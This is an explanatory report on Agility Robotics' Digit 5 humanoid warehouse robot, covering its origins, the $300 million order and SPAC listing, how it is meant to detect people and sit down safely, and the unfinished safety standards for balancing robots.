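# Agility Robotics' Digit 5 humanoid robot and its $300 million in orders

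## What Agility announced and where Digit came from

Digit 5 is a two-legged robot that Agility Robotics, a company in Salem, Oregon, builds for factories and warehouses. The company unveiled it on 15 September 2026 and has not yet delivered one to a customer. The robot is 5 feet 11 inches tall and weighs 284 pounds. Agility designed it to work near people on an open floor, whereas earlier Digits have had to stay behind physical barriers. In its press release, *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work* (2026), the company calls this "cooperatively safe", its own term for a robot that is supposed to detect people nearby and make itself safe.

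The barriers matter commercially as well as for safety. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, argued that nobody can put 150 robots into a warehouse if each needs its own "10-by-20 plexiglass set of walls" (Bloomberg, in Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). Barriers also limit the jobs a robot can take over from people. Digit 4, the generation now in use, mostly moves and stacks plastic bins. Agility wants Digit 5 to load machines, sort and sequence parts, and inspect them.

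When Agility announced Digit 5, it claimed more than $300 million in multi-year orders and promised selected customers early access in the first half of 2027, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Agility’s New Digit 5 Robot Has $300M in Orders*. General availability, when any buyer can order one, should follow by the end of that year, according to secwatch.observer's *Agility Robotics-Churchill XI SPAC set to close Nov 4* (2026), an automated summary of a securities filing. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) points out that, according to the filings, the order is for 1,000 robots and comes from a single related party, meaning a customer with a tie to the company, such as a shareholding, that accounting rules require it to disclose. The order also depends on contractual milestones, as Demaitre (2026) had already reported in June in *Humanoid maker Agility Robotics to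 go public through SPAC merger*.

### From Oregon State to the warehouse

Agility grew out of university research on how animals walk and run. Two of its founders, Jonathan Hurst and Damion Shelton, met as doctoral students in robotics at Carnegie Mellon University, according to a company profile by Contrary Research. Hurst became a professor at Oregon State University, where he worked on ATRIAS, a robot for testing theories of legged movement. ATRIAS walked and ran outdoors over uneven ground, which persuaded Hurst that legged robots might one day be commercially viable. In 2015 he and Shelton, who had co-founded a 3D-imaging company, started Agility with Mikhail Jones, the graduate student who had led the work on ATRIAS's control software.

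Their first well-known robot was Cassie, a 2017 machine that was just a pair of legs modeled on an ostrich. Researchers used it. Digit followed in 2019, when Agility added a torso, arms, sensors and more computing power.

Warehouses were not the only plan at that stage. The carmaker Ford took the first two Digits off the production line and tested them for last-mile delivery, the final stretch of a parcel's journey to the customer, in combination with self-driving vehicles. The narrower focus came later. Hurst told investors in June 2026 that the company had looked at hundreds of applications before it concluded that "picking up bins and totes is an awfully good beachhead market". (A tote is the reusable plastic bin in which warehouses move goods.)

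That choice led to the fourth generation, which Agility showed at a Chicago trade fair in 2023. The Robot Report noted at the time that most earlier humanoids had been for research laboratories, while this one was for warehouses and distribution centres. It stood about 5 feet 9 inches and weighed about 140 pounds, roughly half what Digit 5 weighs. Agility also gave it a head with animated LED eyes. The head isn't technically necessary, but it shows people nearby which way the robot is facing and whether it is about to move.

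Peggy Johnson took over from Shelton as chief executive in March 2024. She had run Magic Leap, a maker of augmented-reality headsets, and before that had been an executive at Microsoft and Qualcomm. In March 2026 the company shortened its everyday name to Agility, though the listed company is still Agility Robotics, Inc.

Demaitre lists the main backers as the chipmaker NVIDIA, Amazon, SoftBank's Vision Fund 2, the German parts maker Schaeffler, the Taiwanese electronics manufacturer Foxconn, the investment firms DCVC and Playground Global, and Abico. Several of them also do business with Agility. Schaeffler uses Digits in its production, Amazon has tested them in its warehouses, and NVIDIA supplies computing hardware and simulation software. This overlap is fairly ordinary for a young industrial company, but it makes praise or an order from a backer weaker evidence of demand than the same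 from a company with no stake in Agility.

### Why a robot with legs

A humanoid robot has roughly the layout and size of a human body, with two legs, a torso, two arms and usually something like a head. It doesn't have to look human in other ways. "We've never set out to build a machine that looks like a person," Hurst told investors in June, according to ABC News' *Agility Robotics heads to Wall Street in a $2.5B bet* (2026). The Digits that customers use today have knees that appear to bend backward, like a bird's, and hands that are more like claws than fingers.

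Digit's knees bend the opposite way from a person's, partly because its legs descend from Cassie's and partly because this keeps the space in front of its body clear for the load. A person who squats in front of a shelf pushes their knees toward it. *Agility Robotics’ humanoid Digit robot is working hard* (Goldman, 2024) describes Johnson explaining the unusual knees on stage at a technology conference in Utah in July 2024. Contrary Research says the arrangement also helps with stability and movement in cramped or cluttered places. Digit 5 has a new leg design, which Agility says handles repetitive lifting better.

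Digit's grippers suit the work of lifting totes, which are standard boxes with rims. That work requires a firm hold at many heights more than it requires ten fingers, and fingers add parts that can break. Agility designed the 2023 model's hands to reach high and low and to pull, pick up and set down the containers common in e-commerce warehouses. Fingers become useful when the job changes to handling small or irregular objects, and Digit 5 will accept a five-fingered hand as one of several attachments.

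The case for a humanoid is that it can do the work people now do between a warehouse's other machines, in a building whose aisles, shelves and stairs were designed for people. Conveyor belts, robot arms and wheeled carriers work well where everything arrives in the same place in the same way. But a fixed arm handles only what comes within its reach, so the customer has to arrange the line around it, and a typical wheeled carrier cannot lift a tote off a shelf and put it on a conveyor. Sacra's *Humanoids Enable Brownfield Retrofits*, a piece of investor research, argues that a customer who buys humanoids avoids a long capital project and does something closer to adding a worker. NVIDIA's *Humanoid Robot ‘Digit’ Powered by Whole-Body Control Foundation Model* also argues that humanoids avoid costly changes to buildings, though NVIDIA is both an investor in Agility and a supplier to it.

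The argument is reasonable, but it has not described Digit so far. A robot that must work inside a walled workcell requires a change to the building and cannot move to wherever it might be useful. Much of the promised advantage over a fixed arm therefore depends on Digit 5 doing what Agility says it will. An advantage over wheeled robots is even harder to show. Most warehouse floors are flat, so the ability to handle stairs and ramps matters in only some buildings, and a wheeled base can carry arms as well. Bloomberg's report on the unveiling also described legged humanoids as less predictable than similar machines on wheels, and a bigger safety risk. A robot on two legs has to keep balancing and can fall on someone if it loses power.

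Johnson bases her case for demand on labour. She told investors that companies are bringing production back to the United States, older workers are retiring, and younger ones do not want repetitive, injury-prone jobs. Agility's management estimates the American market at about $1 trillion, but the company is selling shares, so its estimate deserves little weight. Contrary Research, which is sympathetic to the labour argument, notes that the rate at which American warehouse and transport workers quit rose sharply after the pandemic but has since returned to its earlier level. Few humanoids of any make do paid work yet. According to Nexithon Technologies, Alex Zhou, founder of the robotics company LinkerBot, told Bloomberg in October that about 20,000 were installed worldwide last year. He estimated that only a number in the low thousands were working and that buyers had wanted most of the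 others for entertainment.

### Renting a robot

Customers can buy a Digit outright or rent it under an arrangement called robots-as-a-service (RaaS). Like a software subscription, RaaS has a recurring fee, which covers the robot and its software, maintenance and support.

GXO, a logistics company that runs warehouses for other firms, is the clearest example. It piloted Digit in late 2023 and signed a multi-year RaaS agreement in June 2024, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Agility joins Nasdaq as Digit humanoid robots expand* (2026). At a GXO site in Flowery Branch, Georgia, wheeled robots bring totes to Digit, which lifts them off and sets them on a conveyor. Agility's cloud software, Agility Arc, coordinates the handover. GXO pays a fee to have the totes moved and does not have to own or repair the robots.

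Renting lowers the customer's risk in trying a new kind of machine, because they can return a disappointing robot at the end of the contract. It shifts that risk to Agility, which pays to build the robot at the start, recovers the cost over months or years, and is responsible for repairs in the meantime. A large rental order can therefore use a lot of cash before it brings any in, and its headline value is a poor guide to when money will arrive.

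### The SPAC merger and the S-4

Most of what outsiders know about the $300 million order comes from Agility's decision to go public and how US law treats that decision. The company chose to merge with a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell with no business of its own. SPACs are also called blank check companies because they raise cash from investors before looking for a private company to merge with.

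The shell was Churchill Capital Corp XI, which the former Citi banker Michael Klein founded and leads. In November 2025 it filed to sell 30 million units at $10 each (Renaissance Capital, *Michael Klein's SPAC Churchill Capital XI files for a $300 million IPO*, 2025). Each unit consisted of one share and a tenth of a warrant. Each full warrant gives its holder the right to buy one share later for $11.50. The proceeds of such a sale go into a trust account while the managers look for a target. By June 2026 the trust held about $420 million, and the managers had chosen Agility, at a value of $2.5 billion before any new money.

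Shareholders of a SPAC then vote on the merger, and each can also redeem shares for a portion of the cash in the trust. Somebody who supports the deal but doesn't want to own shares in the merged company can vote yes and still redeem. Many seem to have done so here. More than 84% of the votes cast were in favour, yet holders redeemed about 61.5% of the SPAC's ordinary public shares, for roughly $10.29 each, according to secwatch.observer's *Churchill XI holders approve Agility Robotics merger* (2026). Because nobody can know in advance how much cash shareholders will withdraw, SPACs usually line up other investors who agree to buy shares directly, in what is called a PIPE (private investment in public equity). Foxconn led this one. Finally, the shell issues new shares to the private company's owners and takes its name. The old Agility's shareholders end up holding most of a listed company,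 which can use the cash left in the trust to run the business.

The vote and the new shares both require disclosure, which the SPAC makes in a single registration statement called the Form S-4. It files this with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator. According to the legal text of an Agility Robotics press release, the form includes a proxy statement, which tells the SPAC's shareholders what they are voting on, and a prospectus for the shares that Agility's owners will receive. The filing meant publishing audited accounts, risk factors, important contracts and dealings with related parties, none of which Agility had to publish as a private company. An ordinary stock-market flotation would have required much the same disclosure.

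Where the S-4 and a press release differ on the order, the S-4 is more reliable, because a material misstatement in an S-4 exposes the people responsible for it to legal liability. The S-4 is still the company's own account.

### From agreement to first trade

Agility was already citing the $300 million figure on the day it announced the merger, before the September announcement. The S-4 had been public for eleven days when the company unveiled Digit 5, so reporters could check the claim against the filing immediately. The S-4 dates below come from secwatch.observer's *SEC declares effective Churchill XI/Agility Robotics S-4* (2026).

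- 24 June 2026: Agility and Churchill XI announced their merger agreement and said they expected it to bring in more than $620 million, provided no SPAC shareholder redeemed.
- Between then and early September: the companies submitted a draft S-4 to the SEC in confidence, as Agility Robotics announced in a press release.
- 4 September: Churchill XI filed the S-4 publicly.
- 15 September: Agility unveiled Digit 5.
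- 13 October: the SEC declared the S-4 effective, which cleared the way for the shareholder vote.
- 30 October: Churchill XI put the expected proceeds at about $465 million before expenses.
- 2 November: its shareholders approved the merger.
- 4 November: the merger closed, and the shell, until then a Cayman Islands company, became Agility Robotics, Inc., of Delaware.
- 5 November: the shares began trading on Nasdaq under the symbol AGLT. They opened at $11.26, against the $10 price in the deal, as Rojas (2026), in *Agility Robotics becomes first public pure-play humanoid robot maker*, reported, and closed the day at $11.51.

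## How Digit 5 is meant to detect people and make itself safe

A robot arm bolted to a factory floor is easy to make safe because when someone cuts the power, brakes lock its joints and hold it in place. A two-legged robot needs power to balance, so cutting the power makes it fall.

Digit 5 weighs 284 pounds, or 129 kilograms. If its centre of mass is 0.9 metres above the floor, about half its height, the energy of a fall is mass times gravity times height:

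129 kg × 9.81 m/s² × 0.9 m ≈ 1,100 joules

The falling robot would land with about as much energy as a 25-kilogram bag of cement dropped from four and a half metres. This estimate is a little high, because the robot's body has some thickness and its centre of mass would come to rest above the floor. A person underneath would also not absorb all of the energy. But if the robot toppled stiffly, like a pole, its head would come down at about 7 metres per second.

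The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a founder of iRobot, was "way too close" to a Digit when it fell several years ago, according to *Why iRobot’s founder won’t go within 10 feet of today’s walking robots*. Scientific American reported that he has not approached a walking one since and advises others to stay at least 3 metres from any full-size walking robot. *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity*, by Brooks, includes a separate piece on what engineers must still solve before people can safely stand near two-legged robots. He points out that a robot twice as tall has about eight times the mass, and he estimates that it falls with eight times the energy. The energy is closer to sixteen times as much, because the larger robot also falls twice as far. Videos of people standing beside child-sized humanoids are therefore poor evidence that it is safe to stand near a machine like Digit 5.

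Besides falling, a humanoid can injure people with its arms. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, told MIT Technology Review that a robot arm could badly injure someone by hitting them in the throat with a fraction of the force it needs to carry a 15-kilogram bag. According to the same article, a study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, identified stability as the main safety problem for humanoids.

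### Stopping without falling

Engineers sort the ways of stopping a machine into categories. A category 0 stop cuts power to the motors at once. A category 1 stop keeps the power on while the machine slows down, and cuts it only when the machine is still. (In a category 2 stop the machine halts and the power stays on.)

A Category 0 stop suits a fixed arm but can do harm in a humanoid. The motion-control company Synapticon argues in its talk *The Robot Out of the Cage* that cutting torque at the wrong moment makes the robot unstable. Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, which comes from Agility's safety partner FORT Robotics, adds that the resulting fall could be more dangerous than whatever prompted the stop.

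A category 1 stop is better, but it works on a two-legged robot only if the robot ends up in a position it can hold without power. A standing robot has to keep its motors running to balance, and it can still fall. A robot that sits down uses its motors to lower itself gradually onto a broad base, where it can safely lose power. However, sitting down takes longer than stopping upright.

### What Digit 4 has, and why it stays in a workcell

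Agility learned some of this by trial and error. Its third-generation robot at first had only a remote emergency stop, according to *Built for the Real World*, an essay the company published shortly before the Digit 5 launch. Engineers then added a safety controller, a separate computer that can stop the robot regardless of its main software's commands. They put the controller outside the robot, and the robot fell when communication between the two failed.

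Digit 4 has an onboard safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a dedicated industrial computer that steps in if the main control system has a bug or makes a bad decision. The robot makes a category 1 stop if it loses communication. It also has emergency stop buttons on its body and on a wireless pendant, as Agility Robotics announced in 2025. Its parts exchange stop commands and sensor signals over EtherCAT, an industrial network, using an added safety protocol that detects late or damaged messages.

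The PLC provides safety functions at "performance level d". heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit* defines this as a chance of dangerous failure between 0.00001 and 0.0001 percent per hour, or one failure in every one to ten million hours. That is very good for one robot, but Agility's large order is for a thousand. *Agility Launches Digit 5* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a 20-hour working day. On that schedule, the thousand robots would run for 7.3 million hours a year and, at the same performance level, have between one and seven dangerous failures. A dangerous failure means that a protective function would not work if someone needed it, so it would hurt someone only if a person were in the way before staff found the fault.

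These features are ordinary on most factory machines but were rare in humanoids. Melonee Wise, then Agility's chief product officer, complained at a trade show that the humanoid industry was "silent with regards to safety" and that its robots lacked even a basic red stop button, Tech Briefs reported.

None of them detects a person, though. An emergency stop works only when somebody presses it, and anyone reaching for the button on the robot's body is standing where the robot might fall. Digit 4 does have sensors. McKinsey's *Humanoid robots* reports that the Digits Amazon tested had 360-degree vision and lidar, which measures distance with laser light, but still had to work in partly segregated areas. Sensors good enough to find a tote may not detect people reliably enough to keep them safe.

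So Agility kept the workcell. In McKinsey's *Meet your robotic coworker*, Johnson describes its barriers as about waist high. They are meant to keep a falling robot from landing on someone, according to Stacker's *Before AI robots enter your home, they're learning to work in warehouses*. Digit's work also has to fit inside the barriers. In Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations* (2025), Wise said that good tasks for Digit involved picking items off a line and moving them elsewhere in the same zone.

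### From detection to sitting down

Agility uses the term "cooperatively safe" to mean that the robot will work "at a safe distance" from people, as the company specifies in its essay. It does not claim that the robot could bump into someone harmlessly.

Safety researchers treat those as different methods. *Somatic Safety* (2025) describes a model by Malik and Bilberg with four methods: a monitored stop, guiding the robot by hand, speed and separation monitoring, and limits on power and force. Digit 5 seems closest to speed and separation monitoring, in which a machine tracks its distance from people and slows or stops before it can touch them. Limits on power and force make light contact tolerable, but they would do little to protect people if the 129-kilogram robot fell over.

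Digit 5 continuously watches for people using "multiple sensor technologies", according to Agility's launch release, quoted in *New Humanoid Worker Bot Seems to Cower When It Encounters Humans* (Pearl, 2026). Combining technologies makes sense because they have different weaknesses. For example, a camera works poorly in dim light, while lidar supplies its own light but can misread glass.

AI software then has to identify whether the sensors have picked up a person. Johnson gave the example of a robot that comes down an aisle and must recognise her as a human and "not a stone pillar". Real cases will be harder, such as someone crouching behind a pallet or leaning into a rack with only their legs showing. Johnson also told McKinsey that AI can hallucinate and that Agility could not let such a big, heavy robot act on a wrong answer.

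Koetsier calls the safety controller independent, and Bloomberg's report in Claims Journal describes a software-based safety control that drives the robot's response in real time. The controller is separate so that the software that plans the robot's work cannot override a stop. If a person walks up while the robot is placing a tote, the controller should stop the robot even if the task software is directing it to finish. But the controller can act only on what the detection system reports, so if that system misses someone, the robot will carry on even if the controller works perfectly.

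Once Digit 5 has detected a person, it can avoid them, stop, or sit. Agility has not described the thresholds for each response, but a natural rule would be to steer around somebody far away, stop for somebody nearer, and sit for somebody very close. Johnson has also talked about powering off parts of the robot, which could let the arms lose power while the legs keep balancing. In Agility's launch video, the robot ducks down low.

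Lights and sounds warn people when the robot is about to move. Someone wearing ear protection with their back turned may miss these warnings, so they can only supplement the automatic response.

In October 2026 Agility added equipment from FORT Robotics. *Agility Robotics Wants To Make 500 Humanoid Robots Safe, Not Just One* (Koetsier, 2026) describes a pendant that lets a supervisor stop a robot, and a system that gives Digit information from beyond its own sensors. The pendant resembles the one Digit 4 already had. The outside sensing is more important because it could cover places the robot cannot see.

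### What NVIDIA supplies

The human detection system is Agility's own, but its software runs on an NVIDIA computer called IGX Thor. NVIDIA (2026) announced in June that Agility was the first company to integrate parts of Halos for Robotics, NVIDIA's package of safety hardware, software and inspection. Agility uses IGX Thor and Halos Core, the operating system that the safety software runs on.

IGX Thor has to both recognise people and run safety functions. Recognising people requires a large, fast processor running complicated software, while a safety function should be simple and easy to check. NVIDIA handles this by putting a small "safety island" on the chip, with its own power, clock and connections. It is physically isolated from the main processors, so it can still respond if they freeze or overheat. The chip also has more than 22,000 built-in mechanisms for detecting faults, including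 tests of its own logic and memory.

One version of Halos Core makes a similar division in software. It splits the computer into two isolated parts, with Linux for the AI and a second operating system, QNX, for safety-related functions. QNX is a real-time system, designed to finish urgent tasks within a known time. Another version of Halos Core runs only Linux.

These safeguards protect well against a computer that breaks, but much less well against one that runs without a fault and still fails to recognise a crouching person, since no memory test will find that error. In its essay, Agility says it wants to measure how often its AI models fail and why, detect failures as they happen, and keep checking the models after deployment in case their performance drifts. It has not yet published any such measurements for Digit 5.

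Agility's essay and NVIDIA's technical account also omit the types of sensor on Digit 5, their range and blind spots, the robot's reaction time, and the time it needs to sit down. It is unclear which version of Halos Core Agility chose, and whether the safety controller runs on NVIDIA's safety island or on a separate PLC like Digit 4's. Johnson told McKinsey that Agility had solved the problem of cooperative safety, but outsiders cannot check that without these details, and independent certification was still to come when NVIDIA made its announcement.

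### How much room the robot needs

The missing times matter because they determine how far away the robot must notice someone. Robot safety standards have a formula for this, which in simplified form is:

S = H × (R + T) + V × R + B + E

- S is the distance between person and robot at which the robot must start to react.
- H is the speed at which the person walks toward the robot.
- R is the reaction time, from the moment the person comes within that distance to the moment the robot begins to stop. It includes capturing an image, recognising the person and sending the command.
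- T is the time the robot then needs to reach a safe state.
- V is the robot's speed toward the person.
- B is the distance the robot travels while it is stopping.
- E is an allowance for errors in the measured positions, and for how far someone can reach in before a sensor registers them.

Suppose the person walks at 1.6 metres per second, the usual assumption in safety engineering, and the robot walks at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to react and 1.5 seconds to sit, and travels 0.5 metres in the process. The robot's figures are guesses, since Agility has published none.

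S = 1.6 × (0.2 + 1.5) + 1 × 0.2 + 0.5 = 3.42 metres, plus E

So Digit 5 would have to detect the person about 3.4 metres away, before any allowance for sensor error. That happens to be close to the 3 metres Brooks recommends. Changing the assumptions one at a time gives these results:

| Case | Distance before allowances |
|---|---|
| Starting assumptions | 3.4 m |
| Reaction takes 0.5 s | 4.2 m |
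| A supervisor notices and presses the pendant after 1 s | 5.5 m |
| Sitting takes 3 s, with the same travel | 5.8 m |
| Robot is already standing still when the person approaches | 2.7 m |
| Robot stops on its feet in 0.5 s, travelling 0.25 m | 1.6 m |

Most of the distance comes from the person walking during the 1.7 seconds the robot takes to react and sit. Making the robot sit faster therefore shortens the distance more than slowing the robot down does. Each extra tenth of a second of reaction time adds 26 centimetres. The pendant is useful for stopping a robot that is malfunctioning, but it is far too slow to prevent an ordinary collision.

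Stopping on its feet would cut the distance by more than half, which is presumably one reason Agility has kept that option. But the robot would still be balancing when the person arrived.

A circle 3.4 metres in radius covers about 37 square metres, twice the area of the 10-by-20 enclosure that Agility's Daniel Diez complained about, if he meant feet. The circle is much less of an obstacle than a wall because it moves with the robot and anyone may walk into it. But each time someone does, the robot may have to interrupt its work, and in a busy aisle that could happen every few minutes.

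### Blind corners and other failures

If a rack hides the person until they are 2 metres away, then on the starting assumptions they reach the robot about 0.8 seconds after they appear, when it is less than halfway through sitting down. Moving slowly would not solve this, because even a robot that was already standing still would need 2.7 metres to sit in time. The robot could stop and stay standing, or the person could stop, but the robot cannot rely on the person stopping.

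Even better onboard sensors can't see through a loaded rack. NVIDIA's *Robotics Safety* presents Digit as an example of "inside-out" safety, which relies on the robot's own sensors. For blind corners and high racks, it recommends "outside-in" safety, which uses cameras mounted around the building. FORT is one of the companies developing systems from NVIDIA's outside-in design, though Koetsier doesn't mention whether Agility will use that version.

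With external cameras, any delay in processing images or sending a warning adds to the reaction time. In NVIDIA's design, the software discards warnings that arrive too late, and another program checks for blocked cameras, lost connections and unusual lighting. If the images become unreliable, the robot goes back to relying on its onboard protection, which works in an aisle the robot can see down but is inadequate at a blind corner.

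The same design can also temporarily switch off a robot's own safety reactions. In NVIDIA's example, once cameras confirm that nobody is near a trailer, an autonomous forklift works inside it at full speed without mistaking the walls for obstacles. Koetsier describes FORT's equipment as extra protection for Digit, so Agility may never use this option. If it did, the external cameras' failure to detect a person would be much more serious.

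Missed detections are probably the hardest failure to rule out. Engineers can make the software treat anything vaguely human as a person, but then the robot will also sit down when it detects coats and cardboard boxes. Customers who are paying for work will not tolerate many of these stops. The figures to request from Agility are how often the system misses people at the required distance, in the postures and lighting of a real warehouse, and how often it stops unnecessarily.

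Carrying a load makes a fall more dangerous and sitting down harder. The 50 pounds (23 kilograms) that Digit 5 can lift, held a metre above the floor, adds more than 200 joules to the energy of a fall. If the robot holds the load 0.4 metres in front of its body, their combined centre of mass moves forward by about 6 centimetres, and its legs have to compensate while it sits. A large tote may also block its view of the floor just ahead. Letting go of the tote would free the robot's arms, but the tote could land on someone's feet, while holding on makes sitting down harder.

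When someone pushes the robot, it may be unable to stay both still and upright. If an 80-kilogram person walks into the standing robot at 1.6 metres per second and stays in contact, both will move at about 0.6 metres per second. If the robot behaves like an upside-down pendulum with its centre of mass 0.9 metres above the ground, it needs a foot about 0.2 metres ahead of its centre of mass to recover. If its foot doesn't already reach that far, it must take a step, even though the safety system has commanded it to stay still. It will step away from the person who bumped it, but perhaps toward somebody else. Agility has trained Digit's balance and whole-body movement in NVIDIA's simulation software, which should make such recoveries more reliable. Physical tests are needed to establish how Digit 5 behaves when someone pushes it halfway through sitting down.

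Last, the robot may fall on someone who is already close. The separation formula assumes that the stop works, but a dead battery, a broken joint or a patch of oil could prevent a controlled sit even if the robot has detected everyone nearby. From a slight lean, a stiff robot of this height takes a little over a second to reach the floor. It can land on anyone within about 1.8 metres, or farther away if its arms are stretched out. Allowing for such a fall would increase the separation distance from 3.4 metres to more than 5. That distance is hard to keep in a warehouse aisle, so Agility has to make falls very rare or make the robot fold up on the spot instead of toppling.

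### Legs or wheels

Bloomberg's objection to legs is mostly right about the physics. A robot with a wide, heavy base stays upright when its power goes off, so it can use an ordinary category 0 stop. If it stops in half a second, it needs the 1.6 metres in the last row of the table, and it is safe once it has stopped. It also never has to put out a foot to catch itself. A wheeled robot has fewer ways to go wrong, though it can still hit someone, and a tall one with a heavy load can tip over.

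Agility relies mainly on the design to keep people safe. Digit 5 is supposed to avoid people early, so that it rarely has to do anything abrupt, and to sit down when they come close, which removes the danger of a fall before they reach it. The company has a reason to accept the added difficulty of legs. Johnson told McKinsey that these robots have to walk down narrow aisles, and a wheeled robot that reaches high shelves with a heavy load needs a broad base to stay stable. Legs let Digit be narrow and tall, but it has to balance constantly. That is a poor tradeoff for a customer with wide, flat aisles, but it may be a good one where aisles are tight, provided that Digit 5 can sit down quickly and reliably while holding a full tote.

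## What standards and tests would show that it is safe

So far, Agility is the only source for the claims that Digit 5 is "cooperatively safe" and can sit down in time. As of early December 2026, no outside body was known to have certified the robot for any use, including work without barriers. Agility mentions no certificate in its essay on cooperative safety, nor does Bloomberg in its launch report in Claims Journal. The lack of certification is unsurprising, since no customer has received the robot.

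Buyers of industrial machines usually want more than that. In a field inspection, an engineer from a testing laboratory visits one installation and checks the machine, its guards, its wiring and its surroundings for hazards. The result applies only to that installation. For product certification, which covers a model, a laboratory tests samples and reviews the design against a named standard, then usually returns to the factory to check that later units match. Buyers have to check what each certificate covers, because a certificate for a battery or an emergency stop circuit doesn't show that the robot can detect people.

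Even a certified robot needs a risk assessment at each site, because a robot that is safe on an open floor may be dangerous at a blind corner or when carrying a sharp steel part. The employer, or the integrator who installs the robot, lists the ways it could hurt someone at that site, estimates how likely and how severe each injury would be, and adds protection until the remaining risk is acceptable.

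### The field inspection of November 2025

Agility has publicised one outside inspection, which was of an earlier Digit. The company's post *Beyond the Hype*, which *The Latest From Agility* dates to 24 November 2025, says that Digit passed a field evaluation by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory (NRTL) at a customer's e-commerce fulfilment site. An NRTL is a laboratory that OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, recognises as competent to test certain products. Agility did not name the laboratory or the customer.

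According to the post, such audits examine mechanical, shock and interaction hazards on site and check that the equipment fits with OSHA's General Duty Clause, which requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards. Digit had been working at putwalls, the racks of compartments in which warehouses sort goods into individual orders. Passing the audit allowed Agility to give it a second job recycling totes.

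There were almost certainly barriers around the robot, although the post doesn't mention them. Agility Robotics wrote in 2026 that every humanoid it had deployed in the field worked behind barriers. The laboratory therefore probably inspected a robot that people could not walk up to, and had little reason to test whether the robot would detect people.

Agility's marketing overstates the result. *While others build prototypes, Digit is safely at work* calls Digit "regulatory-approved", and both that post and a policy paper by Agility Robotics describe the inspection as an "approval". OSHA recognises testing laboratories, but it did not approve Digit. Its *Certificate of Recognition* for one of these laboratories, the Southwest Research Institute, restricts the laboratory to "testing and certification only within the current scope of recognition". Agility concedes that field evaluations are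 "site-specific", but argues that passing one proves Digit is ready for real-world applications. The pass is decent evidence that the robot inspected was ready for the particular application evaluated.

The inspection is hardly evidence about Digit 5. In the month of the announcement, Johnson said Agility had "the first prototype together in our labs" for cooperative safety, according to OODA Loop's *Agility Robotics sharpens safety focus*. Digit 5 has new legs and a new system for detecting people, and it is supposed to work without the barrier that probably protected people most at the inspected site. Agility's experience of preparing for an inspection may carry over.

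### What ISO 10218 requires when people share the space

The main international standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot and is mainly for manufacturers. Part 2 covers the whole application, including the gripper, the workpiece and the layout, and is mainly for integrators. The American version, ANSI/A3 R15.06-2025, adopts both parts.

ISO 10218 allows people to share a robot's space without a fence if the application protects them in another way. For example, it can use speed and separation monitoring, which is the method closest to Digit 5's, or limit the robot's power and force, with limits that vary by part of the human body. The integrator has to justify the chosen method in a risk assessment and then verify that it works in the finished installation.

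The 2025 edition absorbed ISO/TS 15066, an earlier document that contained the contact limits, and replaced the term "cobot" with "collaborative applications", as the anonymous website Humanoid Liability notes. The new term matters for Agility's claim because no robot is collaborative by itself. An arm that is harmless with a foam gripper becomes dangerous when it holds a knife. Likewise, however good its sensors are, Digit 5 can only be cooperatively safe at a particular job in a particular place, and Agility cannot certify that remotely from Oregon.

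A more basic problem is that ISO 10218 does not cover walking robots. In its proposal for a new standard, ISO explained that ISO 10218 leaves out the risks of mobility, that the standard for driverless industrial trucks (ISO 3691-4) excludes actively balancing robots, and that the standard for service robots (ISO 13482) does not address industrial sites. A separate ISO draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes actively balancing ones. In the United States, OSHA added the robot standard UL 3300 to the list that its recognised laboratories can use from 31 December 2025, according to PRIA's *UL LLC Levels Up*, an automated summary of the official notice. But UL 3300 is for robots in areas such as service, education and entertainment, so it does not address the lack of a standard for walking robots in warehouses.

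Agility says it built Digit to comply with ISO 10218, with the American standard for industrial mobile robots (R15.08), and with several general standards. These include ISO 12100, on risk assessment, and ISO 13849, which defines the performance levels of safety controls. This is the company's own assessment, and none of these standards has a dedicated test for a machine that falls over when it loses power.

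### The draft standard for robots that balance

ISO is writing a safety standard, ISO 25785-1, that should apply to Digit. It will cover industrial mobile robots with "actively controlled stability". ISO defines these as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, including two-legged robots, four-legged robots and robots that balance on wheels. The draft addresses all significant hazards that arise when customers use such a robot as intended or misuse it in ways the manufacturer could reasonably foresee.

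The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so a certificate would not extend to a shop or a home. Diez told Bloomberg that "the path to getting to the home is through industry", but the company acknowledges in its essay that it would need new evidence for home use. The draft also leaves out hazards from freezers, explosive dust and dangerous loads such as molten metal or acid. The freezer exclusion could matter to a food distributor.

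A bigger limitation is that Part 1 covers only the robot. ISO plans a Part 2 on integrating these robots into applications. A warehouse arguably needs Part 2 more, because safety in a shared space depends heavily on the application.

Neither part is ready. A working draft of Part 1 existed by June 2025, according to *ISO/WD 25785-1*, a listing by Serbia's standards institute (ISS). By mid-2026 ISO had moved it to stage 30.20, when committee members comment on the draft, but it had not published the standard by early December. After the committee settles those comments, national standards bodies vote for 12 weeks on a Draft International Standard, and usually for another eight on the final text. Humanoid Liability estimates publication in 2027, which looks optimistic unless the comments are mild. Agility plans to give selected customers early access in the first half of 2027, so they will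 probably receive Digit 5 before anyone can certify it to the finished standard. A laboratory could still usefully assess the robot against the draft.

Agility has a large part in the drafting. The company says it is "contributing to and leading projects within" the ISO working group and the American R15.08 committee, which is preparing a technical report on the same kind of robot. Automation World described Agility as spearheading the ISO standard. In a statement that the Senate Commerce Committee published, Agility names Boston Dynamics as a partner in developing "responsible, industry-led safety standards". According to Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built*, manufacturers, safety engineers and other specialists in the working group spend several days at a time debating the wording, and smaller groups work on unresolved questions between meetings.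 Novanta, which sells components to robot makers, also takes part.

So Agility is helping to write the rules for its own product. This is normal for technical standards, and few people outside these companies know how a 129-kilogram humanoid falls. Rivals in the group can stop one company from writing its own design into the standard. They are less likely to oppose terms that all manufacturers want, such as a generous time limit for a robot to reach a safe position. Safety managers from the robots' customers would be useful members of the group.

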